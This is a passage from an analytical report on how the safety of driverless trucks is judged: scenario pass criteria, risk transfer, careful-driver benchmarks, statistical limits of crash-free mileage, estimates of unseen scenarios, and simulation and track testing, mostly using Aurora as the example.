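Failures also differ in how much harm they do. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) accounts for this by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then summing the results over the whole domain. In the two-class example, suppose a failure on a hard mile does 20 times as much harm as one on a routine mile. Hard miles then account for about 95% of the harm, but only half the failures and a thousandth of the distance. Real roads are probably similar, since Aurora observes that many of the most dangerous scenarios are also the rarest.

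A weakness in one scenario can put the risk on particular people. A truck may rarely pass a motorist changing a tire on the shoulder, so it can give such people too little room and still have an excellent average. But the motorist bears all the risk of that weakness and benefits little from the truck's safer driving elsewhere. Road workers and police officers at crash scenes are in the same position.

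### Three meanings of constant performance

"Constant performance" could mean that the truck has the same failure rate in every class, that it beats a careful human driver by the same margin in every class, or that it meets each class's own pass criterion. The truck would behave very differently in rain under each definition.

A truck might reliably detect the hardest-to-detect object it must stop for at 200 meters on a dry road and at 160 meters in moderate rain. These ranges are invented, but the braking values are the ones used earlier for stopping distances. At 65 mph, the truck stops in 120 meters on the dry road, with 80 meters to spare. On the wet road it needs 183 meters, which is more than its 160-meter detection range, so it must slow down. How much depends on how the operational design domain is defined.

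Requiring equal failure rates would mean that the truck must be as unlikely to crash in rain as in sunshine. To have the same 80 meters to spare in rain, it would have to slow to about 42 mph, which would add about 50 minutes to a 100-mile drive. Even that might not make the rates equal, because other drivers skid more on wet roads and a slow truck on an interstate is a hazard. A developer could also comply perversely, by letting the truck drive worse in dry weather.

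Steady performance can be defined as an equal margin over a careful human driver, which allows for rain making driving harder for everyone. Suppose a careful human fails once in a million dry miles and once in 200,000 wet ones, and the truck has to be twice as safe. It may then fail once in 2 million dry miles and once in 400,000 wet ones. Its failure rate is five times higher in the wet, but it is still twice as safe as the human.

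Human performance figures for each scenario are hard to find. Koopman and Widen point out that a fair comparison has to match the road, weather, vehicle and driver. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the state's turnpike. A developer would need similar data for wet downgrades at night, stranded motorists and every other class of scenario. A fixed margin over human performance can also be too lenient or too strict. For example, requiring a truck with lidar to be twice as good as a human may be too lenient for spotting an unlit pedestrian, but may be unachievable for understanding a police officer's hand signals.

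**Each class meets its own pass criterion.** Suppose the truck must stop at least 10 meters short of the object. To do so in this rain, it would have to slow to about 58 mph, which would add about 11 minutes to a 100-mile trip. It would have less room to spare than on a dry road, but it would pass in both conditions.

Pass criteria are the most workable of the three. Engineers can set one for each class before service begins and test the truck against it, without waiting for crash statistics on every kind of human driving. They can also make the criterion stricter where a failure would do more harm. Constant performance in this sense means that the truck's safety does not depend on the scenario, although its speed and room to spare do.

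A developer that writes its own pass criteria can make them easy or adjust them after seeing the results. It should fix each criterion before testing and justify it by an outside standard, such as what a careful driver would achieve. It should also specify how often the truck must pass, because one successful stop in the rain is little evidence that the truck will stop reliably.

The average is still useful because a vehicle's combined record on the road can reveal trouble in a class of scenario that nobody thought to list, which tests of the listed classes would miss. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an automated vehicle against both "global" criteria, which apply to that combined record, and "scenario-based" criteria, which apply to the risk in particular situations. The group includes engineers from the truck maker MAN and the inspection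 company TÜV SÜD, and the work comes from a project on driverless trucks between logistics centers. The paper leaves open how the two kinds of criteria should connect, including how to divide an acceptable total risk among scenarios.

They also point out that choosing a speed means trading physical safety against mobility. A truck that drove very slowly in every shower might pass all its tests, but few shippers would use it. The choice between 58 and 42 mph therefore depends partly on how much delay society will accept for a given reduction in risk.

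### The case for judging by total harm

Under the principle of positive risk balance, an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human driving does, so a truck may be worth putting on the road even if it does worse than humans in some scenarios. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving adopted this principle in 2017, and Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry has used it as its main guide to acceptable safety since then. They also describe an influential 2017 argument by Kalra and Groves of the research organization RAND that a technology even 10% safer than human drivers should be put into use rather than held back until it is nearly perfect.

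The example of the two-class truck shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose human-driven trucks fail once in a million routine miles and once in 20,000 hard ones, while automated trucks fail a tenth as often on routine miles and twice as often on hard ones. The table gives the failures per billion miles if humans drive every mile, if automated trucks drive every mile, or if humans drive the hard miles and automated trucks drive the rest.

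| Miles | Humans drive everything | Automated trucks drive everything | Humans drive only the hard miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,049** | **200** | **150** |

Putting the automated trucks on every road prevents about 850 failures per billion miles. A regulator who refused to allow them until they matched humans on hard miles would accept those 850 failures to prevent 50. Waiting until the trucks performed equally well in every scenario would be even less justified, since rain will probably always be harder to drive in than sunshine.

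But removing hard miles from the truck's domain gives the lowest total harm, so even someone who cares only about that total should want to know how the truck does in each class of miles that could be excluded. The trucks' overall advantage also depends on hard miles staying rare. If hard miles become 1 in 100, the automated trucks have only about 26% fewer failures than humans, compared with 81% fewer before, and at about 1 in 56 they have no advantage.

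The argument from total harm is strongest when a class of scenarios cannot be excluded from the operational design domain. No operator can schedule trips to avoid every stranded motorist. If a truck does worse than a human driver around stranded motorists but better everywhere else, the only way to exclude that weakness may be to take the truck off the highway. Keeping it on the highway would mean fewer victims overall but a higher risk for people on the shoulder, and counting victims alone can't settle whether that is acceptable.

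There is evidence that automated driving can reduce total harm. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists. The separate figures suggest that the overall improvement did not leave pedestrians and cyclists worse off. But these were robotaxis, mostly in cities, and a breakdown by road user does not show how a vehicle performed in fog or beside a broken-down car.

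### Risk transfer and the careful driver

Koopman and Widen consider positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. Their main objection is that total harm can fall while harm to one group rises, which they call risk transfer. They cite an example from researcher Noah Goodall in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall suggests that people may not accept it, even though it saves a net 900 lives. Koopman and Widen think this applies especially when the new victims are vulnerable, such as road workers.

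Koopman and Widen also object that the comparison can mislead. Suppose every automated vehicle has automatic emergency braking and many older human-driven ones do not. The automated fleet might have 10% fewer deaths entirely because of the braking system, even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. They call this a risk subsidy. A new automated truck compared with the average truck on the road could benefit in the same way, so the fair comparison is with a careful human driving an equally new truck.

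Koopman and Widen's third objection comes from the law, which judges a driver by what happened in a particular crash. A good record does not excuse running a red light. In their words, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the computer to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. They note that US regulators already do much the same, usually ordering recalls for specific dangerous behavior rather than a vehicle's total crash rate. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs.

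A risk transfer may still be justified in some cases. If the only alternatives were 1,000 deaths among car occupants and 100 among pedestrians, many people would choose the 100. The objection is stronger when the developer could have avoided the transfer at a reasonable cost, for example by making its trucks slow down or change lanes when passing a stopped car. In that case, lives saved elsewhere don't excuse leaving the weakness in place.

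A "careful and competent" human driver is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver because, as the UK Government explains, the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. The UK draft also says that comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, which would prevent a company from comparing fair-weather miles with a national average that includes snow.

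This benchmark suits a scenario-by-scenario standard because people recognize careful driving by what a driver does. Participants in workshops for the UK government described it as behavior such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed for the conditions, rather than in crash statistics. A careful trucker slows down in heavy rain and moves over for someone on the shoulder. A truck that does neither fails to meet the benchmark in those situations, even if it has few crashes over a year. Two of the draft principles also support this standard. One calls for vehicles to adapt to road and weather conditions and maintain safe margins, and the other calls for them to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

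However, the word "disproportionate" allows some risk transfer. An earlier European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, was stricter. It recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

Regulators elsewhere are adopting a similar benchmark. The UN's new rules for automated driving require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But the benchmark has no numeric threshold. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) found that the earlier EU and UN rules it examined also used human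 performance as a baseline, but did not make clear how developers should deal with concerns beyond overall accident statistics.

When an earlier UK government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56% of respondents were in favor and 39% against, and several wanted a more ambitious one. A higher standard seems reasonable for a truck whose sensors can detect things at night from farther away than a person can see them. A careful human who can't see an unlit pedestrian in time may be blameless, but a truck that can detect that person should stop. The careful driver works better as a minimum for each pass criterion than as the target.

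### The same problem in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when a model does well on most cases but badly on one kind, so they measure worst-group performance, the model's result on the group where it does worst, alongside its average. Much of a driverless truck's perception relies on machine learning, so if a model does badly on one group in the data, the truck may perform badly in a whole class of scenarios on the road.

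*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses invented figures to show how a system can meet its average target while failing a group of people. A train's detection system is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the requirement. But people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk, and 200 times the risk of people with light skin. The solution is to test the system on each group separately and require it to meet the limit for both.

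The same work includes a simpler example, also invented, in which a program recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses mostly cat pictures and correctly measures 94% accuracy, while another uses mostly dog pictures and correctly measures 86%. The worst-group accuracy is 85% in both tests because it does not depend on the mix of pictures.

A worst-group figure can still hide poor performance if the groups are too broad. If a truck developer puts all rain in one group, good results over thousands of miles of drizzle can outweigh failures in a few miles of downpour. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes dividing groups until every case within a group is about equally likely to fail, but concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. Each division also leaves fewer examples in each group, which makes the failure rates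 less certain. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences matter, and physics can help. For example, drizzle and downpours belong in separate groups because they affect grip and detection range differently.

### What to do with a class that fails

When a class fails its pass criterion, the developer can improve the system, slow the truck down or remove the class from the domain.

Improving the system is the only remedy that makes the truck more capable. If the truck is too slow to detect people beside stopped cars at night, engineers can collect more examples, retrain the software or add a better sensor. This can take months, and a change that improves performance in one class can make it worse in another. A truck made more sensitive to faint shapes on the shoulder, for instance, may start braking for shadows. The developer therefore has to retest the classes that used to pass as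 well as the one that failed.

Slowing down is quicker and often works when the problem is a lack of distance or time. Aurora designs its trucks to slow down when conditions are too poor for normal driving, and to pull over when conditions fall outside the domain. But if the truck fails to recognize an object at all, a lower speed does little except make the impact less severe. It can also increase the risk of being hit from behind. Koopman and Widen give the hypothetical example of robotaxis that are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars are, with the other driver to blame every time. A truck doing 42 mph among cars doing 65 could have the same problem, so the developer has to include those crashes when choosing the speed.

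Removing a class of scenarios from the domain is the safest choice when the developer can predict the condition or detect it early. Aurora does this with icy roads. The freight then waits or goes with a human driver, who faces the same ice, so some of the risk remains. The developer can restore the class once the truck passes the tests for it. If the condition is unpredictable, the developer has to remove a wider condition that it can control. For example, if the truck handles stranded motorists well by day but not at night, and neither better software nor a lower speed has solved the problem, the developer has to stop driverless trips at night.

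## How much of the domain daily driving leaves unseen

A developer that sets a pass criterion for every scenario class needs evidence about every class, but hauling freight supplies that evidence very unevenly. The route from Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, so a truck that drove 500,000 miles on it would pass each ramp and bridge roughly 830 times, but it might never come across a person lying in the lane.

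### Much evidence about a few classes

Aurora charts the pedestrians its trucks have encountered by posture (standing, crouching or lying down) and position (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder or in a lane). Its trucks often encounter people standing off the road. Sightings are rarer the lower people are to the ground and the closer they are to traffic, and Aurora marks some combinations, such as lying in a lane, as never observed on public roads.

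The rarest combinations of posture and position are the most dangerous, because a person lying down is harder to detect than one standing up, and a person in the lane is in the truck's path. Daily driving therefore gives the trucks little data about the people they are most likely to hit.

Combinations of ordinary conditions can be rare too. Suppose that 5% of a route's miles are rainy, 40% are dark and 3% are in work zones, and that these conditions are independent. All three then coincide on 0.06% of miles, or 300 miles out of 500,000. That is half of one trip from Fort Worth to El Paso, and the truck might not encounter a worker stepping into the lane in that distance.

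The domain also limits what a company can learn from driverless miles, because its trucks collect them only in conditions where it lets them drive. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that its trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025. Aurora had not yet cleared its driverless trucks for bad weather (Aurora, 2026), so those miles provide little or no evidence of how the trucks handle it.

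Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University called this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. They argue that dangerous events are hard to learn from because they are rare and varied. Two near misses can differ in speed, distance, weather and the behavior of everyone nearby. A developer that doubles its mileage mostly collects more uneventful driving, which does little to train a machine-learning model for emergencies.

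### What half a million miles can show

Aurora's trucks had driven more than 500,000 driverless miles by October 8, 2026, according to a company post reported by Financial Express. The total had passed 370,000 in April, by Aurora's count.

A record with no crashes puts an upper limit on the crash rate. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is:

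P(no crash) = *e*^(−*rn*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *rn* is about 3 and the bound is:

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, *n* miles without a crash give an upper bound of 3/*n* crashes per mile, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a crash-free record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. For 500,000 miles, the bound is 6 crashes per million miles. Half a million crash-free miles are too few to rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be lower.

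According to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026), 1.58 large trucks were in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles large trucks drove in 2024. If none of Aurora's driverless miles included a fatal crash, the bound of 6 per million miles on its fatal-crash rate would be about 380 times the national rate. Aurora would need about 190 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound down to the national rate.

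Less severe crashes are more common, so a developer can learn about them in fewer miles. The table applies the same arithmetic to NHTSA's figures for 2024, which overwhelmingly reflect human driving:

| Crashes counted | Large trucks involved per million miles | Chance of none in 500,000 miles at that rate | Crash-free miles needed to match that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.0158 | 99% | 190 million |
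| Injury | 0.37 | 83% | 8.2 million |
| All police-reported | 1.66 | 44% | 1.8 million |

An average fleet of human-driven trucks would therefore have a 99% chance of covering 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, and a 44% chance of doing so without any police-reported crash. A clean record over this distance cannot distinguish a very safe truck from an average one, though it can rule out a very bad one. A truck that crashed once every 100,000 miles on average would have less than a 1% chance of getting that far without a crash.

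The 190 million miles is also a minimum. A truck exactly as safe as the national average would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, and a truck twice as safe would have a 22% chance. One fatal crash would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would then need about 300 million miles in total.

The national rate is only a rough benchmark for an interstate tractor-trailer. NHTSA counts every truck over 10,000 pounds, including many delivery trucks, on all types of road. In 2024, 25% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happened on interstates. If interstates carried half of all truck mileage, their rate would be about half the national one, and Aurora would need about 380 million miles to show that it matches that rate.

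In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the US rate at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles.

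A large fleet could now cover such distances quickly. Aurora aims to have more than 30,000 trucks on the road by 2030, and if each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would cover 190 million miles in under two weeks. But the company would get this evidence only after putting thousands of trucks on public roads. The calculation also depends on a constant crash rate, and a software release, a new route or a wider weather limit can change that rate. A developer therefore can't simply add miles driven before such a change to miles driven after it.

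Daily driving provides even less evidence about individual scenario classes, and performance has to stay constant in each of them. A class that occurs ten times per million miles would come up about five times in 500,000 miles. Even if the truck handled all five encounters well, its failure rate could be as high as 45%, because a truck that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Showing that it fails at most once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 300 million miles of driving.

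### Attributed collisions and all collisions

Aurora described its driverless record as "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" in its October 2025 letter to shareholders and again when announcing its second-quarter results (Aurora, 2026). The claim covers only collisions attributed to the automated driving system, so it would still be true if other drivers had hit the trucks.

This matters for any comparison with human drivers because NHTSA counts every large truck in a crash, whoever caused it. In about 21% of fatal two-vehicle crashes involving a large truck in 2024, the front of the other vehicle struck the rear of the truck. A company might reasonably attribute most of these crashes to the other driver, but it would have to include them to compare its trucks with the federal rate.

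The cause of a crash is not always so clear. A truck that brakes for a shadow or stops in a bad place can contribute to a crash even if the driver behind was following too closely. In 6.3% of the fatal two-vehicle crashes, the large truck had stopped in the road. A driverless truck that stops whenever its confidence is low could be stopped in the road more often than a human-driven one, and a count of attributed collisions might not show this.

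Federal crash reporting is broader. A standing NHTSA order requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes that meet set criteria. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analyzed 1,493 crashes in which an automated driving system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, regardless of who was at fault. The total is not specific to Aurora or to trucks.

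The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told the US Department of Transportation in October 2025 that "mostly voluntary federal reporting requirements" left truckers and the public uninformed about how safe and reliable driverless trucks are. The association's magazine, Land Line, reported the complaint in *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025).

### Estimating what the trucks have not met

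Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 4.5 million commercial miles through January 2026. Most of them must have been driven with a human on board, since the driverless total passed 370,000 only in April. These supervised miles are weak evidence about how often a driverless truck would crash, because the human could step in. But they are good evidence about what happens on the road, and a developer can use them to estimate how much it has yet to see.

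The Good–Turing rule provides such an estimate. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The rule needs only two numbers from a log of events:

share of future events from new classes ≈ classes seen exactly once / all events logged

Suppose a developer logs 100,000 events, such as cut-ins, hard braking and objects in the lane, and sorts them into classes. If 200 of these events are each the only one in their class, about 200/100,000, or 0.2%, of future events will belong to a class not in the log.

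This works because the next event on the road is in almost the same position as one taken out of the log at random. Of the 100,000 logged events, 200 are the only one of their class, so an event taken out at random has a 0.2% chance of belonging to a class that the other 99,999 don't include. The next event therefore has about the same chance of belonging to a class not yet in the log.

If the trucks log one event every 5 miles, they will meet an event of a new class about once every 2,500 miles, or once every two or three trips between Fort Worth and Phoenix. That is quite often for a log that already covers 500,000 miles. Most of these events will probably be harmless, since the rule counts a strange piece of litter the same as a person in the lane.

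The estimate depends on how engineers define the classes. If they group a sofa, a ladder and a person lying down as "object in the lane", few events will be the only one of their class. If they treat every small difference as a new class, almost every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A figure of 0.2% therefore means little without the list of classes. Engineers should settle that list before they count, so that they can't lower the estimate by merging classes.

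The rule also assumes that events are independent, which they often aren't. One storm might produce 40 logged events of a class the trucks had never encountered before. The class would then count as familiar under the rule, even though all 40 events came from one afternoon. Counting each class at most once per storm, or once per day, would give a more accurate estimate.

Most importantly, future driving has to resemble the driving in the log. A new route breaks this assumption, and a new season or type of trailer can too. A log from the road between Dallas and Houston might support an estimate of 0.2% for that road, but the desert highway to Phoenix could produce blowing dust and other unfamiliar events on the first day. Those events wouldn't make the estimate wrong, because it only applies to the road between Dallas and Houston.

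A developer can correct for a change in how often familiar classes occur by weighting its results. In the example of the program that recognizes cats and dogs, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* shows that both testers would have calculated an accuracy of 90.7% if they had weighted their results by the real ratio of about three dogs to four cats. A truck developer could weight its results for rain and darkness in the same way before opening a new route. But weighting can't supply results for a class that has never occurred. To get those results, the developer has to drive the new route with a supervisor, start a separate log and watch how quickly new classes appear.

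### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The Good–Turing rule estimates how often a truck will meet something new, but not whether it will cope. ISO 21448 addresses both by dividing scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system can handle them safely. Aurora gives an example of each:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Driving around a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Driving on icy roads |
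| **Unknown** | A helicopter landing on the highway | An oversized load, such as a wind turbine blade, that the developer had never considered |

Aurora's trucks encounter disabled vehicles on the shoulder every day, so the company has plenty of evidence about them. Aurora did not train its system to detect aircraft, but it expects the system to track the helicopter as an object of no particular type and drive around it. This is a prediction rather than a test result. Choosing the helicopter as an example also made the scenario known, as would happen with any example of an unknown scenario.

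A scenario can be known even if no truck has encountered it. Aurora has never observed pedestrians in some of the positions on its chart, but its engineers know people can end up there and can prepare for those cases on a test track or in simulation. Aurora treats such scenarios as a separate group in its testing.

Aurora's engineers look for unknown scenarios by brainstorming, studying crashes and testing on roads, on tracks and in simulation. A developer can move a known scenario from unsafe to safe by adding a countermeasure and showing that it works. For example, a developer that had overlooked oversized loads might discover the problem when its truck misjudges the length of one on a supervised trip. It could then keep its driverless trucks away from such loads, improve the tracking software and lift the restriction once the truck passed its tests.

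Restricting the domain does not always keep the truck out of unsafe scenarios. Aurora's trucks stay off icy roads, but if a bridge freezes sooner than forecast, a truck already on its way could still drive onto ice. The developer therefore has to consider how reliably a restriction keeps trucks out of unsafe conditions, as well as how sensible it is.

A software release can make a scenario unsafe without engineers knowing it, even though they had correctly classed it as safe before. The classification may also have been wrong from the start. A truck can pass a stranded motorist safely 50 times because the next lane happens to be free each time, and engineers who look only at the outcomes might conclude that it handles stranded motorists well.

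The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much unknown and unsafe scenarios could matter. If 0.2% of events are of a new class and the truck handles 99% of those safely, one event in 50,000 will be both new and mishandled. At one event every 5 miles, that is once every 250,000 miles. Human-driven trucks are in a police-reported crash about once every 600,000 miles, although many mishandled events would not end in a crash. The 99% is invented, and it is the hardest number to measure because the developer would have to test the truck on things the developer had not thought of. It therefore matters a lot whether the system can avoid an object it can't identify.

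Aurora calls the unknown and unsafe area the core challenge and aims to shrink it. No developer can show that the area is empty, because that would require a complete list of everything that could happen on the road, and there is no way to check that such a list is complete. More driving cannot show it either, because the 3/*n* bound shrinks with every clean mile but never reaches zero. Even a Good–Turing estimate of zero would mean only that every class in the log had occurred at least twice. New kinds of vehicles, loads and road layouts also keep appearing, so even if the area were empty today, it might not be next year.

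## Testing the scenarios that daily driving does not supply

A freight truck may run for years without coming across a stalled car on an unlit curve in the rain. To find out how the truck would respond, its developer has to create the situation in simulation or on a test track. Most of the evidence about the rarest scenario classes comes from such tests, so the quality of that evidence depends on how the developer chooses them and how closely they resemble real driving.

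### Aurora's three groups of scenarios

Aurora groups scenarios by whether its trucks have encountered them regularly, rarely or never, and it builds tests differently for each group.

Engineers need to invent little to simulate regular events, because they can build the simulations from what the trucks' sensors record. Operators flag useful moments during supervised trips, and software flags others. When an operator takes over, the trip no longer shows how the truck would have coped alone, but engineers can recover some of that evidence by replaying the moment in simulation.

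For rare events, Aurora also varies the recording, so that one encounter produces many tests. Aurora's *Online to Offline* (2020) describes an early example, in which a vehicle ahead suddenly pulled into a street parking space, Aurora's system hesitated to steer around it, and the operators took over. Reviewers diagnosed the problem from the recording. Engineers then built 50 simulations of the encounter, including an exact copy and versions in which the parking vehicle moved at different speeds. They used these to adjust the software before testing it on the road again.

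Aurora has no recordings of events its trucks have never encountered, so it builds those scenarios from the pre-crash typology that NHTSA published in 2007. The typology sorts police-reported crashes into 37 types by what happened just before them, such as a vehicle changing lanes or approaching a stopped one. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes how Aurora simulates thousands of variations of the types relevant to the road between Dallas and Houston. Beuse, the company's chief safety officer, writes that engineers deliberately make these tests extremely challenging.

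The typology helps keep a developer from overlooking an ordinary kind of crash. But it describes crashes that human drivers had, each involving at least one car or other light vehicle, so it leaves out crashes solely between heavy trucks and mistakes that only a computer would make. NHTSA has since reviewed such typologies for automated driving and worked through five sample scenarios: a rear-end approach, a lane change by the vehicle ahead, a vulnerable road user, crossing paths and a merge.

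Waymo reports in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) that, after more than ten years of road testing, its collection of scenarios converges to a representative set for a given domain. The set covers situations in which Waymo's vehicle has to respond to someone else's action. The published results concern robotaxis in San Francisco and Phoenix, so a developer of interstate trucks would have to show separately that its own scenarios converge.

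### From a stopped vehicle to a pass or a fail

A vehicle stopped in the lane is a simple scenario, but it can have severe consequences. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using partial automation, which requires the driver to watch the road.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024), a set of slides from May 2024, lists a stopped vehicle in the truck's lane among the scenarios that Aurora's trucks had never encountered, so engineers had built it from the crash typology. Once a truck does encounter one, engineers can start from the recording instead. They would label the vehicle, reproduce the scene and check that the simulated truck behaves as the real one did.

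Aurora's *Scaling Simulation* (2021) defines a simulated scenario as a set of starting conditions plus the criteria for passing. Here the starting conditions would include the truck's speed and lane, the position of the stopped vehicle and the movement of the traffic around them.

Engineers then vary the scene. In Beuse's examples, they move the stopped vehicle, put cones on one or both sides, add traffic in the next lane and change the curve of the road. With cones on both sides, the truck can only brake, and if there is traffic on the left, it needs a gap to change lanes.

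Engineers can build such variations by hand or write rules that a program uses to generate them. In an early trial of automatic generation, Aurora's rules placed its vehicle 250 to 500 meters from a merge on roads with speed limits above 50 mph. The program produced more than 100,000 highway scenarios in a few hours. Aurora still built some tests by hand because this let engineers set the pass criteria more carefully.

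Aurora judges a run by comparing the truck's actual response with a minimum expected response. Beuse's slides illustrate both responses but give no numbers. A measurable minimum might require the truck to stop at least 10 meters short of the vehicle, or to pass it with at least a meter of clearance and without making another driver brake hard.

Aurora's *Recognizing and avoiding a stopped vehicle* presents one successful run, in which a truck at highway speed detects a stalled vehicle more than 150 meters ahead. Simulated traffic blocks the next lane, so the truck slows, waits for the traffic to clear and drives around the vehicle. If a truck at 65 mph detected the vehicle at exactly 150 meters, it could stop in time on a dry, level road (120 meters under the earlier assumptions) but not on a wet one (183 meters). Engineers therefore have to repeat the test across the weather, slopes and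 loads in the domain.

### What each kind of test can show

A truck can hit a stopped vehicle because it detected the vehicle too late, chose the wrong response or braked too weakly. Different tests expose these faults:

| Test | What engineers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Run new software on recorded sensor data that people have labeled | Whether the software detects and identifies the vehicle | What the truck would do next |
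| Planning | Compare the software's planned path with an expert driver's | Whether the truck would respond as a skilled driver did | What would follow if it chose another path |
| Synthetic | Run the software in a virtual scene | How the truck and the traffic affect each other, in many variations | Whether the scene is realistic |
| Track | Drive a real truck on a closed course | How real sensors, brakes and tires perform | How strangers behave on a public road |

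The traffic in a recording cannot react to changes in the truck's behavior. If new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind repeats its original motion and may drive through the truck. In a synthetic test, a simulated driver can brake in response, but the result then depends on how realistic that driver is.

The computer running the software also matters, because a test on an ordinary computer can miss a processing delay that would lengthen the truck's stopping distance. James (2026), in *PlusAI shares its scalable V&V frameworks for Level 4 autonomous trucking*, reports that PlusAI, another US developer, tests its software both alone and with vehicle hardware.

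Track tests let engineers stage dangerous scenes repeatedly. Aurora uses them to collect data on people lying along, across and diagonally to the lane. Trucking Dive describes company videos of a driverless truck passing a stopped vehicle on a track. In other videos, from a site in Pittsburgh, trucks respond to an SUV changing lanes aggressively and to a pedestrian dummy moving into their path.

Track runs are slow. By the rule of three, 30 successful stops in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Simulation can supply thousands of runs, and engineers can repeat a sample of them on the track to check the simulator's results.

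### Reconstructing 29 fatal crashes

Aurora also tested its system in simulations of past fatal collisions. Its engineers used the available data to recreate those that occurred between 2018 and 2022 on the Dallas–Houston route and involved human-driven Class 8 trucks, the heaviest US class. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision, and Beuse reports that the system would have prevented all 29.

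This is plausible, because fatal crashes often begin with a driver who is tired, distracted or going too fast, and a system without those faults should avoid many of them. Aurora also varied the speeds and positions in the 29 crashes and reports consistently strong performance, but gives no pass rate.

The result is still weak evidence about overall safety, because Aurora used its own simulator and nobody can reconstruct a crash exactly from the data left behind. The company later applied the same method to 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) warns that its simulations may differ in detail from the original crashes. It also makes a weaker claim, that the system would not have caused any of the crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them.

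Some simulations test only the truck's decisions. If a simulator gives the software a pedestrian's position, the test can't show whether the sensors would have detected that person in time. Aurora says most of its California videos show how the system learns to make decisions, and that a separate simulation tool tests its long-range perception. It does not specify which kind of simulation it used for the 29 crashes.

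Aurora's count includes only collisions that its system could have initiated, so it leaves out crashes in which a car swerves into a truck whose driver did nothing wrong. Aurora also does not say how many crashes it examined in total. Even if the 29 were a random sample of the collisions that trucks initiate, a system that failed to prevent one in ten such collisions would have about a 5% chance of preventing all 29.

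The exercise's largest gap is that it cannot show where Aurora's system would crash and a human would not, because the original driving ended in a death in every reconstructed case. If an automated fleet prevented all 29 crashes but caused ten others by stopping suddenly in traffic, it would still score 29 out of 29. To find the other ten, engineers would have to run the system through a large sample of ordinary trips, including those on which nothing went wrong.

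### Covering combinations of conditions

A single scenario can occur under thousands of combinations of conditions. In the stopped-vehicle scenario, engineers might vary six attributes: the vehicle's position, the light, the rain, the traffic in the next lane, the shape of the road and the truck's load. If each has four values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. There are 15 ways to choose two attributes out of six, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, or 240 pairs in all. Each test covers 15 pairs, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and about 20 well-chosen ones are enough.

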